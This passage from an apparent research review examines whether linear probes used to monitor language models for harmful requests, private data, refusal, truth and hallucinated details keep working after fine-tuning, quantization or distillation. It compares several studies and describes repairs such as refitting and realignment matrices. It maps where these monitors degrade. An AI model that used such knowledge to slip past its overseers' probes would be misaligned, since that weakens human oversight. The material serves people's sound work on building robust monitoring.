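| Quantization (five forms) | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Quantization barely affected the probes. It is meant to keep the model's outputs the same, which fine-tuning is not, and it seems to keep the hidden states much the same too. Results were almost identical whether the LoRA matrices were kept separate or merged into the model's weights, so the drop in probe performance came from the new weights, not from how the software applied them.

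The figure for QLoRA may be higher because of the training data rather than QLoRA itself. Duan used only safety data for QLoRA, while the LoRA figure averages over three kinds of data. Harmfulness probes got worse mainly after safety training and changed little after privacy training.

The 1,680 fine-tuning cells also come from only eight training runs, four per model, because the merged versions repeat the LoRA runs. The 43% may therefore not hold for fine-tuning in general.

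The loss varied even more between properties. The next table covers all 12 updates.

| Property | Median AUROC before | Median change | Cells that lost 0.05 or more | Cells that ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57.1% | 28.4% |
| Harmfulness | 0.946 | −0.024 | 35.9% | 4.3% |
| High stakes | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21.0% | 4.0% |
| Refusal | 0.993 | −0.005 | 7.9% | 0% |

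A third of these cells are for quantized models, where almost nothing changed, so the percentages understate the effect of fine-tuning. The published counts imply that after fine-tuning, 82% to 86% of the privacy cells lost at least 0.05 and 43% ended below 0.70. Of the refusal cells, 8% to 12% lost at least 0.05.

Duan suggests that privacy probes are fragile because they detect a narrow detail, such as a phone number in otherwise ordinary text. Fine-tuning may displace the signal for such a detail more easily than the signal for a broad property like harmfulness. A wrong digit in a long answer is also a narrow detail, so some error probes might be fragile for the same reason.

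Developers can partly predict which probes will fail. Duan trained a predictor on facts available before anyone tests the updated model, such as the layer, the kind of update and the probe's original scores. For kinds of update not in its training data, predicted and actual changes had a rank correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.58 for the best table of past averages. For a model not in its training data, the predictor's correlation was only 0.03 higher than the table's. Such a predictor can help developers decide which probes to test first, but it can't replace testing.

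### Refitting and realignment

Duan refitted probes in 42 cells and recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. For example, if a frozen probe had dropped from 0.85 to 0.72, recovering 98% of the loss would bring it back to 0.847. The updated models therefore still encoded these properties, but in directions that the frozen probes no longer matched.

Refitting requires new labels, or at least a new run over the old labelled prompts. Duan also tested a repair that needs no labels at all:

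1. The developer collects a set of ordinary prompts, separate from those used to test the probe.
2. The original and the updated model both process each prompt, and the developer saves the two hidden states from the same layer and token. For prompt $i$, call them $\mathbf{v}_i$ (original) and $\mathbf{u}_i$ (updated).
3. The developer fits a matrix $A$ that turns each updated state into something close to its original. A standard way to do this is to minimise $\sum_i \lVert A\mathbf{u}_i - \mathbf{v}_i \rVert^2$.
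4. From then on, the software multiplies every new hidden state by $A$ before it reaches the frozen probe, whose score becomes $\sigma(\mathbf{w}\cdot A\mathbf{u} + b)$.

In the earlier example with two coordinates, where fine-tuning moved wrong answers from the right to the top, $A$ would rotate every state a quarter turn clockwise, and the old probe would work again. The probe keeps what it learned from the labels, so $A$ only has to undo the movement. The same matrix can also be used for every probe at that layer.

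Duan tested realignment in 216 cells. In 105 of them, the probe had not lost enough AUROC to need a repair, and realignment repaired the probe in all of the other 111. A probe counted as repaired if it recovered half of the lost AUROC, which is a lenient standard, but the typical recovery was close to complete. Privacy probes had lost 0.13 to 0.15 and returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 originally. Harmfulness probes returned to between 0.954 and 0.958, compared with 0.951 originally. The probes got much worse when Duan fitted the realignment matrix to mismatched pairs of prompts or used a random rotation, so the repair depended on matching each prompt to itself.

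To realign an error probe, the developer would also have to run the same answers through both models to get matching pairs of hidden states, because the original and fine-tuned models usually write different answers. Realignment also can't compensate for a change in the mix of errors. If the errors that remain after fine-tuning were already hard for the probe to detect before it, they would still be hard to detect after realignment.

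### Frozen probes that kept working

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, tested frozen probes after much heavier training and found almost no loss. The probes came from four base models. Each had two successors, the developer's own instruct version and a distilled version that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on 800,000 examples prepared with its reasoning model R1.

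The probes separated safe from unsafe requests in XSTest, the dataset Duan used for refusal probes. XSTest pairs safe questions such as "How can I kill a Python process?" with unsafe ones that use the same alarming words. Tsatsos always tested probes on types of request that were not in their training data. The table shows AUROC.

| Base model | Probe on base model | Distilled: frozen | Distilled: refitted | Instruct: frozen | Instruct: refitted |
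|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 | 0.872 | 0.899 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 | 0.925 | 0.948 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 | 0.926 | 0.951 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 | 0.938 | 0.948 |

The frozen probes' AUROC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027. On a second set of requests, from the benchmark OR-Bench, it changed by between −0.015 and +0.053. Refitted probes did better than frozen ones in all eight successors, by 0.006 to 0.033. The successors had therefore become slightly easier to probe, and the frozen probes missed part of that improvement.

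The probes' default cutoff worked less well on the distilled models than their ranking did. With that cutoff, the probes on the base models flagged 29% to 42% of OR-Bench requests that sound harmful but are harmless. On the distilled models, they flagged 38% to 68%.

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, studied a property closer to errors, the truth of short statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." They found the direction of truth by subtracting the average hidden state of false statements from that of true ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, this direction was almost the same (high cosine similarity) in the base model, the instruct version and a version with only supervised fine-tuning.

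A probe built from the base model's direction also worked on the instruct models. Each probe was trained on five sets of statements and tested on the sixth. The table compares the base-model probe's accuracy on the instruct models with that of a probe built from the instruct model itself.

| Statements about | Llama: instruct probe | Llama: base probe | Mistral: instruct probe | Mistral: base probe |
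|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and countries | 94.7% | 95.9% | 95.9% | 95.8% |
| Spanish words | 95.2% | 98.9% | 84.1% | 88.8% |
| Inventors' countries | 88.7% | 92.2% | 87.9% | 90.2% |
| Classes of animals | 98.8% | 96.5% | 99.1% | 98.9% |
| Chemical symbols | 96.2% | 95.1% | 79.9% | 84.2% |
| Scientific facts | 82.5% | 80.9% | 76.1% | 76.3% |

The base model's probe was never more than 2.3 percentage points worse, and it was better in seven of the 12 comparisons.

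For refusal, by contrast, the base model's direction had a very low cosine similarity with those of both post-trained Llama models. Du and colleagues added refusal directions to Llama Instruct's hidden states while it read harmless requests. It refused all of them with its own direction added, but only 8% with the base model's. Removing its own direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 1%, while removing the base model's direction cut them only to 95%.

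Duan's refusal probes were the most stable of all. The apparent conflict with Du and colleagues may arise because they tested whether a direction causes refusal, while Duan's probes only had to recognise unsafe requests. Duan also started from instruct models, which had already learned to refuse, so the largest change in refusal had probably happened before Duan's first measurement.

### Why a large rotation can cost so little

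Tsatsos also found that the direction from safe to unsafe prompts had rotated by 30.5 to 35.1 degrees in the distilled models and by 17.1 to 33.6 degrees in the instruct models. A rotation of 35 degrees isn't large enough to ruin a probe, for simple geometric reasons.

The hidden states of safe and unsafe prompts can be modelled as two round clouds of equal size. A linear probe measures only position along its direction. If the line between the clouds' centres turns by an angle $\theta$ away from that direction, the gap the probe measures shrinks to $\cos\theta$ times the full gap, while the clouds' width stays the same. At 35 degrees, the frozen probe keeps about 82% of the separation, since $\cos 35^\circ \approx 0.82$.

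To convert this into AUROC, let $d'$ be the gap between the centres divided by the width (standard deviation) of each cloud. If both clouds follow a normal distribution, then

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt 2}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The refitted probe on the distilled Llama model had an AUROC of 0.930, which corresponds to a $d'$ of 2.09. Keeping 82% of that leaves 1.71 and an AUROC of 0.887. Even a rotation of 60 degrees would leave 0.77, and only a right angle would reduce the probe to guessing.

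In the distilled models, the frozen probes kept between 0.88 and 0.98 of the separation, more than the 0.82 to 0.86 predicted from their angles. Tsatsos suggests that part of the rotation was in directions that the probes don't read. The instruct models kept 0.88 to 0.99, which was sometimes less than predicted, so this pattern is tentative.

A rotation can leave a frozen probe's scores unchanged. If the centres are 2 units apart along the probe's direction and fine-tuning adds a gap of 1.4 units at right angles to it, the line between the centres turns by 35 degrees. The gap along the probe's direction is still 2, so the frozen probe does as well as before. A refitted probe does better because it can also use the new gap. The results above are consistent with this, since the frozen probes held steady while the refitted ones improved.

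How far a direction rotates during a model update is a poor guide to whether the old probe still works. In Tsatsos's data, the rotation had no clear relation to the change in AUROC. Directions unrelated to safety, such as the one separating long prompts from short ones, also rotated by similar amounts under distillation.

By the same formula, a probe that starts at an AUROC of 0.993 and keeps 82% of its separation loses only 0.015, while one that starts at 0.848 and keeps the same share loses 0.048. Part of the apparent stability of Duan's refusal probes therefore comes from their high starting point. But privacy was still the more fragile property, since the medians imply that privacy probes kept only about 69% of their original separation and refusal probes about 92%.

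In a preliminary run by Tsatsos, reinforcement learning changed the hidden states far less than distillation did. The run included models that other researchers had trained from the same families of base models by reinforcement learning alone. For these models, the average cosine similarity between a prompt's hidden states before and after training was at least 0.9998, compared with 0.79 to 0.96 for the distilled models. The frozen probes' AUROC changed by at most 0.002 on the models trained by reinforcement learning.

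Tsatsos cautions against drawing conclusions about reinforcement learning in general from these models. The measurements also cover only short requests, so the hidden states could have changed more while the models wrote out their reasoning.

### Why the results differ

The two studies of request probes agree where they overlap. On XSTest, Duan's median change of −0.005 is within the range that Tsatsos found. Most of Duan's large losses came from privacy and harmfulness probes, which Tsatsos did not test on the same data, so the choice of which property to probe probably explains much of the disagreement.

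The amount of training doesn't explain why some probes got worse, because distillation on 800,000 examples changed the hidden states a lot without hurting the probes. What the training data covers may matter more. Two of Duan's three fine-tuning datasets targeted behaviour that the probes monitored, and harmfulness probes got worse mainly after safety training. But privacy probes got worse by about as much after safety training as after privacy training, so a match between the training data and the monitored property can't be the whole cause.

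The token position a probe reads could also matter. According to *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, instruct models encode harmfulness mainly at the last token of the user's instruction, and refusal at a later token, after the instruction. Duan's probes read the end of the chat prompt, just before the model's reply, and fine-tuning is meant to change replies. Tsatsos averaged over the last eight tokens of the plain request, and Du and colleagues used the last token of the statement.

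One comparison by Duan supports this explanation. In 12 cells, probes that read the model's response lost 0.082, while probes that read the prompt lost 0.030. Error probes usually read the response, so the prompt results may understate how much frozen error probes lose.

Tsatsos and, in their work on truth, Du and colleagues gave every version of a model plain text without a chat template. This kept the input format the same across versions, but a developer who replaces a base model with a chat model normally starts using a template at the same time. The prompt alone can greatly change a truth direction. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) put the question "Is the following correct?" before each statement given to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For simple facts, the truth direction became almost perpendicular to the one for the bare statement, with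 no change to the weights. Format can't explain Duan's losses, however, because Duan used the chat format both before and after each update.

The choice of layer explains little of the disagreement between Duan and Tsatsos. Duan included six fixed layers, some of which a developer might have rejected, while Tsatsos chose the layer that worked best on the base model. But when Tsatsos tested a simpler probe at every layer, the worst loss was 0.030, smaller than Duan's median loss of 0.037 under LoRA.

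The choice of layer matters more for the results on truth. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on simple statements about cities and tested them on negated ones, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia." At layers 4 to 10, the probes almost always ranked false statements above true ones, and the ranking recovered only in the middle layers. Du and colleagues used layer 12 of Llama, where the effects of truth and negation were still mixed, and none of their six test sets consisted of negated statements. Their probes may have carried over a signal that works only for positive statements.

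No study varied these factors one at a time, so the relative importance of property, training data and token position remains uncertain.

### From requests to wrong answers

Duan's and Tsatsos's probes detect features of requests rather than wrong answers. This makes their comparisons cleaner, because a request for bomb-making instructions is equally harmful whichever model receives it. The labels stay the same after an update, and a change in the mix of errors can't affect the result. When an error probe is used on an updated model, the answers have changed as well as the hidden states.

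An unchanged direction is also weak evidence that other directions are unchanged. *Two Refusals or One?* compared two directions in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, one for refusing unsafe requests and one for declining to answer for lack of knowledge. Their cosine similarity averaged 0.049 across layers, so they were nearly perpendicular. An update could therefore move one without the other, even though both concern not answering.

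Du and colleagues came closer to error detection, but their models judged statements that other people had written. A model can encode that a statement in its input is false and still produce a false statement. Poulis and colleagues treat the truth of a model's input and the correctness of its output as separate questions.

Refitting may also work less well for errors than it did for requests. In Hu's experiments on NQ-Open, probes refitted after LoRA did worse than the original probes in all three models. Duan's 98% recovery is good evidence that a model still encodes the properties of its input, but it doesn't show that the model encodes its mistakes equally well.

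### Reading the answers with another model

A developer can avoid the problem of shifted hidden states by putting the probe on a second model that is not fine-tuned. The second model reads the finished answer, and the probe uses the resulting hidden states. Fine-tuning the answering model can then change only the text that the second model reads.

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, using five instruct models from four families, ranging from 7 to 70 billion parameters. They wanted to find invented names, dates and citations in long answers. A large model with web search labelled each name, date and citation as supported or not. They then trained a probe on each model to score every token, together with LoRA matrices that made the model a better detector.

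On their own models' answers, the Llama probes had an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.90, compared with about 0.72 for semantic entropy. When a probe's model read answers written by another model, AUROC was usually 0.02 to 0.04 lower. Most of what these probes detect therefore seems to be available to any model that reads the text, without the hidden states of the model that wrote it.

The original model, from before fine-tuning, is a natural choice of reader because its probe already exists. If the developer used LoRA and kept the added matrices separate, the software can run the original model by leaving them out, without a second copy of the weights. However, processing each answer a second time adds compute and delay.

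Obeso and colleagues did not test answers from domain fine-tuned models, which may differ more from the reader model's own answers than another general assistant's answers do. Their probes reached an AUROC of about 0.90 for both Llama models on medical questions that the probes had not been trained on, but general models wrote the answers to those questions too.

Even the best probes caught only about 70% of the invented details in long answers at a cutoff that allowed 10% false alarms. The labels also contained mistakes. In a test with deliberately inserted errors, the labelling system found 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged details.

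The model reading the answers may also not have learned facts that the fine-tuned model has. All five probes did better on answers from smaller models than on those from larger ones. Obeso and colleagues suggest that larger models' answers include correct facts that a smaller reading model hasn't learned and so can't identify as true. Similarly, if a model is fine-tuned on new medical facts, the original model could flag its correct answers as mistakes because it never learned those facts.
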